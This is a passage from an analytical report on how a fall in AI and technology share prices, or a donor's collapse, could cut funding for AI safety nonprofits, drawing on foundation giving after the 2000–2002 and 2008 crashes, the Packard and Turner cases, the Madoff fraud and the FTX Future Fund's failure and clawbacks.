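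Anthropic's trading history is too short to estimate the shares' correlation with the market. On 27 November they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). This fits a share that follows the market but moves several times as far. But on the first day of trading, the shares closed well above the listing price while American indexes hit seven-month lows.

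### A portfolio under the falls of 2022

The table below divides a hypothetical donor's $10 billion among asset classes. No real donor has published this mix. The table uses each class's fall in calendar year 2022, with one index or asset representing each class.

| Asset | Share of portfolio | Fall in 2022 | Loss, as % of portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology shares (Nasdaq Composite) | 40% | 33% | 13.2 |
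| AI shares (Nvidia) | 30% | 50% | 15.0 |
| Cryptocurrency (bitcoin) | 20% | 64% | 12.8 |
| US bonds | 10% | 13% | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **42.3** |

The donor ends the year with $5.8 billion. At a 5% payout rate, the donor could give $500 million in grants before the crash and $289 million after it. To keep giving $500 million, the donor would have to raise the rate to 8.7%.

The result depends heavily on which technology shares the donor owns. Meta lost 64% in 2022, about twice as much as the index. If the donor's technology shares were all Meta, the portfolio would lose 55%. Todd's guess that an AI crash might halve donors' capital lies between the two results. Exchanging all the cryptocurrency for bonds would reduce the original loss from 42% to 32%, even though 2022 was an unusually bad year for bonds. (In 2008 good-quality US bonds gained about 5%.)

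Now suppose the donor is not allowed to sell the AI shares for another year. The shares are worth $1.5 billion after the fall, but the donor has to pay every grant out of the other $4.3 billion. Giving $500 million would use nearly 12% of that.

### Whether the new money spreads the risk

Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and many of them are about to become rich enough to make large donations. If even a few dozen took an interest in AI safety, nonprofits that Coefficient Giving had turned down would have many more donors to ask. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July that he did not expect the organization to be overwhelmingly dominant in future. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Five percent of that would equal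 all the funding Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026.

This would make the field much less dependent on the judgement and solvency of one couple. It would do less to spread the risk of a fall in asset prices, because many of the existing donors have invested in Anthropic too. On Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences should provide 64% of the field's money in 2026. Each of them either invested in Anthropic's 2021 round or gets money from someone who did. Including the OpenAI Foundation raises the share with some link to Anthropic or OpenAI to 77%. That figure overstates the exposure, since Anthropic may be a small part of some of these fortunes and some investors may have sold their stakes.

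Donors who hold ordinary technology shares may also have some exposure to Anthropic. Class N shares, held mainly by Anthropic's business partners, make up 42% of the company. Amazon and Google are large investors, so their shareholders indirectly own part of Anthropic. Anthropic will join the Nasdaq 100 index on 21 December, and anyone with a fund that tracks the index will then own its shares through the fund.

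The OpenAI Foundation's stake helps against bad news that affects only Anthropic. If Anthropic lost customers to OpenAI, or a court ruled against Anthropic, the Foundation might become richer. But the two stakes would probably fall in value together if investors lost faith in AI companies in general, which is the kind of crash Todd warned about.

So the second premise looks right for a crash in AI shares and for a general recession, and weaker for trouble at a single company or in cryptocurrency alone. But even if donors' fortunes fall together, the field can still be better off than if some of them had never given. Suppose older donors give $1 billion a year and Anthropic's shareholders add another $1 billion. If a crash then cuts the older donors' giving by 30% and the shareholders' by 60%, the field still receives $1.1 billion a year, more than it did before the shareholders began giving.

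By then, organisations may have hired enough people to spend $2 billion, and would have to cut their budgets by 45%. The damage from a crash will depend partly on how fast organisations expand, and on whether the charities and donor-advised funds that receive Anthropic shares sell them as soon as they can.

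## How far foundations cut grants when their endowments fall

The third premise is that grants fall when wealth falls. Whether they do, and how far, depends on donors' rules and habits as well as the size of their losses. The best evidence comes from American foundations, which report their assets and grants every year and went through two big falls in share prices, in 2000–2002 and in 2008. As a group, they cut their grants far less than their assets fell. But one of the richest, which owned little except shares in one company and its spinoff, cut its new grants by two thirds.

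### The payout rule and asset averaging

US law requires a private foundation to spend at least 5% of its previous year's assets each year on grants and other charitable expenses, so the minimum rises and falls with the endowment. A foundation that spends more can count the excess towards the minimum for several later years (Lawrence and Mukai, 2010, *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates*). The rule covers foundations such as Good Ventures, but not shares that donors still own personally or money in donor-advised funds.

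Lawrence and Mukai cite a 2009 survey in which about four in five foundations based their grants budgets mainly on their assets. Half of these used the previous year's value. More than a quarter used the endowment's average value over several years, usually two to five.

Suppose a foundation has assets of 100, 110 and 120 at the end of three successive years, and a crash then reduces them to 90. If it spends 5% of the latest year-end value, its budget falls 25%, from 6 to 4.5. If it spends 5% of the three-year average, its budget falls only 3%, from 5.5 to 5.33, because the 90 replaces the oldest value in the average, 100, which is not much higher.

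Suppose the crash reduces the assets to 24 instead. The table shows both cases, assuming that assets stay at the lower level because investment returns exactly cover the grants.

| | Fall to 90: 5% of latest value | Fall to 90: 5% of three-year average | Fall to 24: 5% of latest value | Fall to 24: 5% of three-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget before the crash | 6.00 | 5.50 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
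| First budget after it | 4.50 | 5.33 | 1.20 | 4.23 |
| Second budget | 4.50 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 2.80 |
| Third budget | 4.50 | 4.50 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Averaging gives grantees of the badly hit foundation two years to find other money, but by the third year it no longer makes any difference, and their grants still fall by 78%. If markets recover within those two years, the foundation may never have to make most of the cut, so averaging helps much more in short crashes than in long ones.

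Averaging also uses up the endowment when prices are low. In the first year after the fall to 24, the foundation that averages spends almost 18% of its remaining assets. If its investments earn nothing for three years, it pays out 8.0 in total and has 16.0 left. Under the same conditions, a foundation that spends 5% of the latest value pays out only 3.4 and has 20.6 left, so it can give more from then on.

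Averaging is less common among independent foundations, the type that matters most here. According to figures in Candid's *Foundations and the Great Recession*, 56% of community foundations used it, compared with 17% of independent foundations, which include most family foundations and held about four fifths of all foundation assets in 2008.

### The crash of 2008

US foundations' assets fell by 17.2% in 2008, from $682.2 billion to $565.0 billion. Large endowments mostly fell further, with a median fall of 28.4% among the 25 largest foundations. Craig's *New Financial Realities*, an essay for the annual report of the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, gives an average return of −25.3% for 89 foundations. They lost less than American shares, which returned −37%, because they also held bonds, cash and other investments. The fall in all foundations' total assets was smaller partly because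 donors gave them $39.6 billion that year. Without those gifts, assets would have fallen by about 23%.

Foundations still gave 5.4% more in 2008 than in 2007. At the start of 2009, the Foundation Center, the research group that compiled these statistics, forecast that giving would fall by 8% to 13% that year. By November it expected a fall at the upper end of that range, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Giving Faces Steeper Decline Than Expected* (2009). In 2010 it estimated that giving had fallen by 8.4% in 2009, from $46.8 billion to $42.9 billion, the largest fall it had ever recorded.

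The final figure for the fall in foundation giving in 2009 was about 2%. Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) put giving in 2010 at $45.7 billion, virtually the same as in 2009 and 2.1% below 2008. Foundation Center became part of Candid in 2019, and Candid also gives a fall of 2% for 2009.

The early estimate was so far off because it came from a survey. The Center wrote to about 5,000 large and mid-size foundations in January 2010, and combined estimates of giving from the 1,248 that answered with economic indicators. It did not survey operating foundations, which mainly run their own programmes, and assumed their giving had fallen by about 8.8%. A year later it could use actual figures for 2009. The Center doesn't seem to have explained why the survey was too pessimistic, but the survey had also underestimated giving in 2008, by less.

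Independent foundations account for roughly two thirds of the revision. The Center first estimated that they gave $30.8 billion in 2009. Its later release implies a figure between $32.5 billion and $32.8 billion, which is 3% to 4% less than in 2008. The foundations' assets had fallen by 19.2%.

### Why giving held up

Averaging helped, and so did higher payout rates. In an autumn 2009 survey, nearly two in five foundations were drawing on their endowments to support their grants budgets. Independent foundations gave away 6.8% of their year-end 2008 assets in 2009 on the first estimate, the highest share the Center had ever tracked, and over 7% on the revised figures. More than two thirds of foundations also cut their own running costs, for example by freezing salaries or travelling less, often to spend more on grants.

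The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, the largest in the country, raised its grants from about $2.8 billion to $3 billion after losing 23% of its assets. Candid gives higher figures, $3.3 billion and $3.8 billion, because it counts all the foundation's spending. Candid thinks the steadying effect of this decision would be hard to overstate, but on the revised figures other foundations' giving fell by only about 3%, so the decision mattered more to Gates's own grantees than to total foundation giving.

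New gifts to foundations also helped. In 2009 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller and his wife Fiona put $705 million into their foundation, and the John Templeton Foundation received a $573 million bequest from its founder.

Total foundation giving includes gifts that do not depend on an endowment, which makes it steadier than the grants of a typical endowed foundation. In 2008, fourteen foundations set up by drug companies gave away $3.1 billion worth of medicine, nearly 7% of all foundation giving. Corporate foundations also get most of their money from their parent companies each year.

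The total also counts grants when foundations pay them, which can be years after they were promised. A foundation that stops approving new grants can therefore keep its payments level for a while. New applicants would get no money from it, even though a researcher with two years left on a grant might not notice any change.

The recovery came quickly enough for these measures to work. Foundation assets rose by about 3% in 2009, and giving passed its 2008 peak in 2011, before adjusting for inflation. If assets had stayed down or kept falling, foundations would eventually have had to cut grants or run out of money.

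### Foundations that lost or cut more

*Many Foundations Have Lost Almost One-Third of Their Assets, Chronicle Study Finds* (Barton and Wilhelm, early 2009) reported the giving plans of 73 large grantmakers. Of these, 39 expected to give less that year, 22 about the same and 12 more.

The MacArthur Foundation had lost almost 24% of its assets but planned to keep its grants at $260 million. The James Irvine Foundation, whose endowment had fallen from $1.9 billion to $1.4 billion, did not plan to cut its grants either. The George Gund Foundation in Cleveland had lost 35% and planned to cut its grants by up to 15%.

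The Ralph M. Parsons Foundation in Los Angeles lost 37% of its assets and planned to cut its grants by 27%, from $19.1 million to about $14 million, even though it set its budget from a five-year average. If the assets had been level before the crash, that average would have fallen by only about 7%, so the formula alone can't explain the cut unless Parsons had been giving well above it. Foundations can change or ignore their formulas, so averaging doesn't guarantee that grants will hold steady.

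The Starr Foundation in New York held much of its wealth in shares of AIG, the insurance company that the US government rescued in September 2008. It lost $1.7 billion, almost 57% of its assets, which left it with about $1.3 billion. If Starr had been giving away 5% of its assets, it would have had to raise its payout rate to nearly 12% to keep its grants level. (Foundations that had placed their money with the fraudster Bernard Madoff could lose all of it, and then no payout rate would help.)

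AI safety has few funders, so foundations in another small field may be a better comparison than the national total. *Diminishing Dollars* (Gould, 2011) examined 54 foundations that supported social justice work and gave less than $100 million a year each. Their assets fell by 29% in 2008, from $16.7 billion to $11.8 billion. Their giving fell by 19% in 2009, compared with 2% for all foundations.

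The smallest funders, with under $50 million in assets, fared worst. In 2008 they lost a similar percentage of their assets to larger funders, but their assets kept shrinking in 2009 while the others began to recover. They gave less in 2009 than in 2005. Gould also projected the grants of 18 foundations up to 2015, assuming returns of 7% a year. Total grants would still be 5.5% lower in 2015 than in 2008. Grants from the small foundations would be 17% lower, even excluding one that was deliberately spending all its money, while those from the medium-sized foundations would be slightly higher than in 2008.

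These projections are weaker evidence than the figures for 2009. The 17% is based on only six small foundations. American share prices also rose strongly in the following years, so the actual recovery may have been faster than projected.

Gould's team interviewed officials at 22 foundations, and nearly all said they had tried to keep grants level after the crash. Several favoured their existing grantees in doing so, by no longer accepting unsolicited proposals, becoming more selective, or making multi-year grants to a core group. Gould concluded that nonprofits looking for new funders would struggle. In a fast-growing field like AI safety, protecting existing grantees would shut out many organisations less than two years old.

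### The Packard Foundation

The earlier fall in share prices hardly affected total giving. US foundation assets fell by 10% between 2000 and 2002, but giving rose by 10%. Ferris and Harmssen (2012), in *California Foundations*, found a similar pattern in California, where assets fluctuated more than giving. They attributed this partly to planned budgets and multi-year commitments, and partly to new foundations and bequests. But in the same years, one of California's largest foundations was cutting most of its programmes.

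David Packard, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, and his wife Lucile set up the David and Lucile Packard Foundation in 1964. When he died in 1996, he left the foundation $6.2 billion in Hewlett-Packard shares and asked the trustees to keep them. They did, and at the start of 2003 shares in Hewlett-Packard and its spin-off Agilent still made up 87% of the foundation's assets, according to The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003).

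The foundation had $13.1 billion at the end of 1999 and briefly held $17 billion in June 2000. Then the shares collapsed, and by October 2002 it had less than $4 billion. It ended that year with $4.8 billion.

Packard's giving peaked at about $615 million in 2000. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Report* (2001), which summarises the foundation's own accounts, lists $614.6 million in grants awarded that year, and its breakdown by programme adds up to $616.3 million. Press reports put the peak between about $450 million and $616 million, but the lower figure is for 2001, after the cuts had begun.

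| Year | Assets at year end | New grants awarded or budgeted |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $13.1 billion | $409 million |
| 2000 | $9.8 billion | $615 million |
| 2001 | – | $455 million |
| 2002 | $4.8 billion | $229 million |
| 2003 | – | $200 million |

In 2000 the foundation lost a quarter of its assets, but it increased its grants by half and doubled its conservation grants. It was carrying out five-year plans that it had drafted in 1998. Over the next three years it cut its grants by 67%, slightly more than the 63% fall in its assets between the end of 1999 and the end of 2002.

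In 2000, 2001 and 2003, Packard's new grants came to between 4.2% and 4.7% of its assets at the end of the previous year. It therefore behaved much like the foundation in the example that does not use averaging, and its grantees had about a year before a fall in its assets led to cuts.

The money that reached charities fell less. Packard promised to honour all its multi-year commitments, and it expected to pay out 8.6% of its assets in 2003 on old and new grants together, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). That is roughly $400 million, twice the budget for new grants. The foundation also set aside at least $20 million to help charities it had dropped or was about to drop.

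The foundation laid off 60 of its 160 staff. The number of grants it made fell from 1,510 in 2001 to 874 in 2002. Its funding for arts groups was set to fall from $15 million in 2001 to $3.5 million in 2003. Funding for a programme that helped nonprofits run themselves better fell from $43.8 million in 2000 to $3 million.

Packard also stopped funding science teaching at 30 Native American colleges, after spending more than $20 million on it. Few other donors were interested in the subject, and Richard Williams, head of the American Indian College Fund, expected the cut to devastate the science movement at these colleges. The Pacific Marine Conservation Council lost 35% of its budget when its Packard grant ended, and it could find few replacements because other funders were cutting grants too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nonprofits Yet Another Victim of Dow Rout as Grants Drop Off*.

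The foundation cut some grants more than others. It kept a seven-year, $230 million grant to the children's hospital named after Lucile Packard, and planned to give $32 million in 2003 to a marine research institute that David Packard had founded. A consultant who had worked with the foundation called the cuts shortsighted and complained that it was keeping the family's commitments while disproportionately cutting the strategic ones.

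In the summer of 2002, after most of the losses, the trustees decided to halve the holdings in the two companies by the end of 2007. In the 2008 crash, the foundation lost 29.5%, about the same as other large foundations. It has never returned to its old size. The Packard Foundation's *Form 990-PF* (2025) lists assets of $8.55 billion for 2024, 35% less than at the end of 1999 even before adjusting for inflation. Part of that difference is money the foundation gave away as grants over those 25 years.

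Two other foundations show how much depended on Packard's circumstances. The Hewlett Foundation, built on the fortune of Hewlett-Packard's other founder, lost $694 million on its investments in 2001. But a bequest from William Hewlett, who died that January, helped raise its assets from $3.7 billion to $5.9 billion, according to the next year's edition of The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Report*. It approved 53% more in grants that year. The Gates Foundation had only 2% of its assets in shares at the start of 2003, and it came through the slump comfortably.

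### Ted Turner and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Unlike Packard's founders, who were dead, a living donor can add money to a foundation, but only from what remains of their fortune. Ted Turner, founder of the news channel CNN, had promised $1 billion over ten years to a foundation supporting the United Nations and $250 million over five years to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. His shares in the media company AOL Time Warner then fell from nearly $7.5 billion to about $1.6 billion in around a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Belt-Tightening at Two Foundations Puts the Squeeze on Charities* (2002).

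Turner decided to spread the pledges over several more years rather than cancel them. Extending a five-year pledge to eight years, for example, would reduce his payments to the Nuclear Threat Initiative from $50 million a year to $31 million. The Turner Foundation, a separate body that mainly supported conservation, halved its grants from nearly $70 million, cut its staff from 19 to six, and announced that it would not consider new requests in 2003.

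This may be the closest historical parallel to AI safety's position, because the nonprofit worked on a catastrophic risk and had a living donor whose wealth depended on a technology boom. The pledge remained in place when the donor's shares fell by almost 80%, but the yearly payments changed.

### Cuts that go beyond the rules

In 2009, foundations mostly spent a larger share of their endowments than usual. American universities, which also rely partly on endowments, have tended to do the opposite. In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014) compared what universities paid out with what their stated policies called for. Universities paid out less than their policies called for after a bad shock, but didn't pay out more after a good one. If averaging gave a university a budget of 5.33, as in the earlier example, it might spend only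 5 to protect the endowment.

The economists call this endowment hoarding. It was strongest when the endowment was close to its value at the start of the university president's term, which suggests that presidents did not want to leave a smaller endowment than they had inherited. Universities also cut staff after such shocks. NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), a summary of an earlier version of the study, adds that universities whose endowments held hard-to-sell assets such as private equity tended to make larger cuts to faculty and secretarial staff than those with more liquid investments.

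Two differences limit how far the evidence from universities applies to AI safety donors. First, the 5% rule sets a minimum for private foundations but not for universities, although a foundation that normally spends more than 5% can still cut down to it. Second, universities are meant to last forever, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe within ten or twenty years has much less reason to save for the long term. The finding about hard-to-sell assets applies more directly, since many of Anthropic's employees cannot yet sell most of their shares.

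### Which of these donors AI safety funders resemble

The table compares the foundations above. The last column shows the fall in grants divided by the fall in assets, so 0 means the funder absorbed the whole loss and 1 means it passed the whole loss on to grantees.

| Funder | Fall in assets | Fall in grants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US foundations, 2008–09 | 17% | 2% | 0.1 |
| MacArthur, 2008–09 | 24% | 0% | 0 |
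| Irvine, 2008–09 | 26% | 0% | 0 |
| Social justice funders, 2008–09 | 29% | 19% | 0.7 |
| Gund, 2008–09 | 35% | 15% | 0.4 |
| Parsons, 2008–09 | 37% | 27% | 0.7 |
| Packard, 1999–2003 | 63% | 67% | 1.1 |
| Turner Foundation, 2001–02 | 79% (Turner's shares) | about 50% | 0.6 |

These are only a few cases, and journalists probably noticed some of them because they were extreme. The 2009 figures for the four named foundations are plans, and the Packard figure counts new grants, not payments. Still, it makes sense that funders that lost about a quarter of their endowments could often maintain their grants, while those that lost much more usually cut them.

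The main AI safety donors rely on technology and AI shares, which makes them look more like Packard or Turner than like the average foundation. Meta's shares fell 64% in 2022, nearly the same percentage as Packard's endowment fell. The national figure of 2% is therefore a poor guide to what these donors would do.

They do have more room to absorb a loss than the Packard case suggests. Suppose a donor keeps giving *G* a year from a reduced endowment *A* that earns a return *r*. The money lasts

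*n* = −ln(1 − *rA*/*G*) / ln(1 + *r*)

years. The next table uses a return of 5% a year and assumes that the donor can sell assets when necessary.

| Fall in assets | Years of level grants if the donor gave 5% a year before the crash | Years if the donor gave 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28 | 10 |
| 50% | 14 | 6 |
| 63% | 9 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 |

A donor who gave 5% a year could keep every grant going for nine years after a loss like Packard's. Packard chose not to, presumably because its trustees wanted the foundation to last. For AI safety donors, the next ten years may matter most. GiveWell reported that Good Ventures wanted to spend faster, which suggests that Moskovitz and Tuna are not trying to preserve their endowment above all else.

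Donors still have reasons to cut grants. A donor who plans to spend a whole fortune and loses half of it has half as much left to spend, and may prefer to start economising immediately. The faster the donor was spending before the crash, the fewer years the remaining money can sustain grants at the same level. Donors also dislike selling shares that they expect to recover. The Packard Foundation's chief financial officer still defended its Hewlett-Packard shares after they had fallen by 74%.

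Much would depend on whether these donors see AI safety as the Packards saw the children's hospital or as they saw the tribal colleges. Coefficient Giving's AI grants are growing so quickly that AI safety now looks like one of the last things it would cut. Nobody can tell yet how donors who came to the field recently would treat it.

The hypothetical portfolio in the previous section would lose 42% in a repeat of 2022, or 55% if its technology shares were all Meta. If grants fell by 0.7% for each 1% lost, as they did for the social justice funders and Parsons, they would fall by roughly 30% to 40%. Donors would cut nothing if they acted like MacArthur, and 45% to 60% if they acted like Packard. A fall of about a third over two or three years seems a reasonable guess, but it is based on few cases, and on donors whose reasons for giving differed from those of AI safety donors.

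Existing grantees would probably notice little in the first year, especially those with multi-year grants such as Epoch AI. New organisations would be in trouble much sooner, because donors can stop approving new grants long before they stop paying existing ones.

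## What happens when a donor collapses: the Madoff fraud and FTX

The donors in the previous section became poorer but could still give. The fourth premise is that when a donor can give nothing at all, other funders do not replace it in time. Two frauds provide a test of this. In December 2008 the investment manager Bernard Madoff turned out to have lost or spent his clients' money, which wiped out several foundations overnight. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and its Future Fund stopped paying grants to AI safety researchers. Both collapses came during a market crash, when the donors best placed to help had just lost money themselves.

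### Foundations that had invested with Madoff

Madoff had been paying old investors with money from new ones. Within days of his arrest on 11 December 2008, at least five foundations announced that they would close, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In Scandal’s Wake* (2009). The largest, the Picower Foundation, had reported assets of nearly $1 billion. The JEHT Foundation, which funded work on criminal and juvenile justice, had made $26.4 million in grants in 2006. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme* (2008) reported that the couple behind JEHT had kept their money with Madoff and that the foundation stopped making grants immediately.

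The Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), a legal nonprofit that defends death row prisoners, had relied on JEHT for nearly 25% of its budget. It was expecting a payment in late December to cover its 2008 costs, so it had probably already spent some of the money it never received. It also lost the funding JEHT had committed for the next three years, according to EJI (2009).

JEHT had also funded most of the group's campaign against sentencing 13- and 14-year-olds to die in prison. Few other foundations worked on criminal justice, and Picower, another big supporter of social justice groups, had closed at the same time. Bryan Stevenson, the group's director, said it would have to reconsider whether it could continue the campaign. The campaign continued, and in 2012 Stevenson won the Supreme Court case that ended mandatory life sentences without parole for children.

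Other grantees depended less on JEHT. Two days before the arrest, JEHT had announced a $4.15 million pledge to a Pew Charitable Trusts project on improving elections. Pew lost more than $3 million of the pledge, but it had put a lot of its own money into the project and carried on more slowly. Physicians for Human Rights lost 29% of the budget for its campaign against torture and said it would continue, but with difficulty.

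In the first month, other funders replaced very little of the lost funding. The activist group MoveOn.org raised $635,000 from its members for four charities that had lost grants. The Open Society Institute and Atlantic Philanthropies matched this, bringing the total to more than $1.2 million, or about 5% of what JEHT alone gave in a year. Atlantic and the Ford Foundation talked to JEHT's grantees about their needs, but JEHT's president thought other funders were unlikely to cover the whole loss.

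Three dozen Jewish foundations met to discuss help for charities, including bridging loans, but did not agree on what to do. Felicia Herman, who ran one of them, compared the Madoff fraud to "a fire in the kitchen of the Titanic". Only a handful of her 38 grantees had lost money in it, and she was more worried about getting all 38 through the recession.

Foundations that had kept only part of their money with Madoff were better off. The Carl and Ruth Shapiro Foundation had nearly half of its $345 million with him, but it still planned to meet all its obligations.

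### What the Future Fund promised and paid

FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The Future Fund said in its launch announcement that most of the money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion, and it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*. The fund did not disclose an endowment.

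The fund published a breakdown of its first few months, up to June 2022. It found projects through more than 100 regrantors, an open call that attracted over 1,700 applications, and its own staff, who chose some of the grants. The totals include a few investments, and the amounts are rounded.

| Source of grants | All causes | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 grants, $31 million | 60 grants, $11 million |
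| Open call | 69 grants, $27 million | 15 grants, $5 million |
| Staff | 25 grants, $73 million | 1 grant, $5 million |
| **Total** | **262 grants, $132 million** | **76 grants, $20 million** |

Regrantors made nearly four fifths of the AI grants, which averaged about $180,000. The fund usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Many of the recipients must have been individuals or new groups, and both are hard for another funder to find and assess quickly.

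McAleese warned that his estimate of $32 million for AI safety by August might be too high, because FTX may not have paid all of it. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* gives a similar figure of $30 million earmarked for AI safety.

Separately from its grants, FTX bought a $500 million stake in Anthropic in 2021 as an investment, and Anthropic did not lose the money when FTX failed. The people winding up FTX sold about two thirds of the shares for $884 million in 2024, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion. The profit went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors. Adding the investment to the grants would make FTX's support for AI safety research look almost 17 times as large as it was.

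### Unpaid grants and abandoned plans

The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX was collapsing. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

Some grantees had received part of their money. Bankman-Fried's family foundation had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million for reporting on pandemics. The first instalment arrived in February 2022, but the foundation put the other two, due in 2023 and 2024, on hold. ProPublica had already assembled a team and said it would use other money to continue the work. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, lost nothing because its trustees had turned down a Future Fund grant after checking the donor.

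University researchers, including at least 20 with grants of over $100,000 each, had received or expected more than $13 million. Some never got the money, and others tried to repay it before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023).

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does technical safety research, had received a $1.25 million grant and still had most of it. ARC decided that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside until ARC could return it. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this a particularly easy decision because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC returned the grant, minus legal and administrative costs, by 2024.

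Lightcone Infrastructure was in a much worse position. It runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers publish, and it received about $4 million from FTX in 2022. According to its head, Habryka, it had spent almost all of this by the time of the collapse, mostly on the websites and on shared offices in Berkeley. FTX had also encouraged it to expand aggressively. It was renovating a hotel to use as a campus when the money stopped, and by early 2023 it had run out of cash.

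Lightcone Infrastructure closed the shared offices in early 2023, although the loss of FTX's money may not have been the only reason. That year it cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, its late-2024 fundraising appeal. It survived partly because two donors with cryptocurrency fortunes, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each.

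### How a clawback works

FTX's grantees also had to worry about clawbacks, which are legal demands to return money received from someone who later went bankrupt. FTX and its related companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and new managers took over to recover as much as possible for the creditors. US law gave the managers two main kinds of claim against people FTX had paid.

1. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, which here meant from about 11 August 2022. It stops a failing company from paying a few favoured creditors in full and leaving the rest with nothing. The managers do not have to prove that anyone acted dishonestly.
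2. A fraudulent transfer claim can go back two years. The usual allegation is that the company moved money out of its creditors' reach. This is harder to prove, so managers tend to reserve it for large or odd-looking payments, but they can bring it even if the recipient knew nothing of the fraud.

The managers typically start by sending a letter asking for the money back, which costs them almost nothing. The recipient can pay, offer a smaller sum or refuse. If the two sides cannot agree, the managers can sue in the bankruptcy court.

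They can also try to recover money that the first recipient passed on. If FTX paid a charity and the charity funded a researcher, the researcher may have to defend a claim too. The charity's employees and suppliers are much safer, because they gave labour or goods in return for the money.

Charities find it difficult to use this defence. A nonprofit may have spent its grant on excellent research, but the research returned no money to FTX. A 1998 US law protects some donations from clawbacks, but only if they came from individuals who did not intend to defraud creditors. FTX's grantees could get little protection from it.

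### What FTX's grantees paid back

FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations. They started with the largest, worked down, and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering. The most expensive lawyers charged roughly $2,000 an hour, so a $25,000 grant would have paid for only about 12 hours of their time. By spring 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing, according to a court examiner's findings quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*.

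Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, paid back $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. One reader of *habryka's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the settlement papers somewhat reassuring for smaller grantees, because the managers had told the court that it would be uneconomical to sue the many people who had received small grants through the charity.

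The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money in a settlement. GiveWell got better terms on $1.5 million that it had received through another charity and already passed on. The two charities each agreed to repay half, less costs, and GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024. In return, the organisations GiveWell had given the money to were protected from claims.

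The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, resisted longer. FTX had paid it at least $6.5 million in 2022, and in October 2023 the managers asked the court for a subpoena to find out more about the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that they ran from May to September. Only the later payments fell within the 90-day period, so the managers would have needed a fraudulent transfer claim to recover the rest.

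Having already spent the money was expensive for Lightcone. Habryka offered the managers about $700,000, which they rejected without a counteroffer. They then sued for $5 million, including a $1 million property deposit that Habryka said had never belonged to Lightcone. Lightcone eventually returned around half of its grants and spent another 15% of their value on legal fees. It had done nearly $4 million worth of work relying on FTX's promise, but FTX's net contribution was about $1.4 million.

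The settlement also used up some of Lightcone's later funding. Tallinn and an organisation linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided $1.7 million towards it, as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would then pay only half of any grant the fund recommended for Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million. Lightcone would have to win almost $2.6 million in new grants before it could receive one in full again. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had declined to give Lightcone money to repay FTX.

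The deadline for suing was two years after the bankruptcy filing. Molly White reported in her newsletter on the cryptocurrency industry that the managers filed over thirty cases in a few days in November 2024, some against nonprofits. Grantees they had not sued by the deadline were generally safe in the United States, unless they had agreed to extend it. Some foreign grantees may have had to wait longer. One in New Zealand planned to wait out that country's six-year limit to be certain.

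For up to two years, then, careful grantees could not safely spend money they had already received. The amounts returned do not reflect this delay or the time people spent with lawyers, which took most of Habryka's energy for a year.

### Open Philanthropy's pause and its new funding bar

Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate to replace the Future Fund. It had no money in FTX, but its available capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta shares had dropped. In its November 2022 announcement, Open Philanthropy did not say by how much, but said that Meta made up less of Moskovitz and Tuna's portfolio than some people assumed. Kahn estimated Moskovitz's fortune at $6.8 billion, but Open Philanthropy said that public estimates greatly understated its resources because they omitted money already in foundations.

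Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments to what it called longtermist causes: AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. It would still honour existing commitments, make some urgent or small grants, and prevent costly disruption to its core grantees. So when FTX's grantees most needed a new funder, the largest one had mostly stopped making new commitments. The pause ended around the turn of the year.

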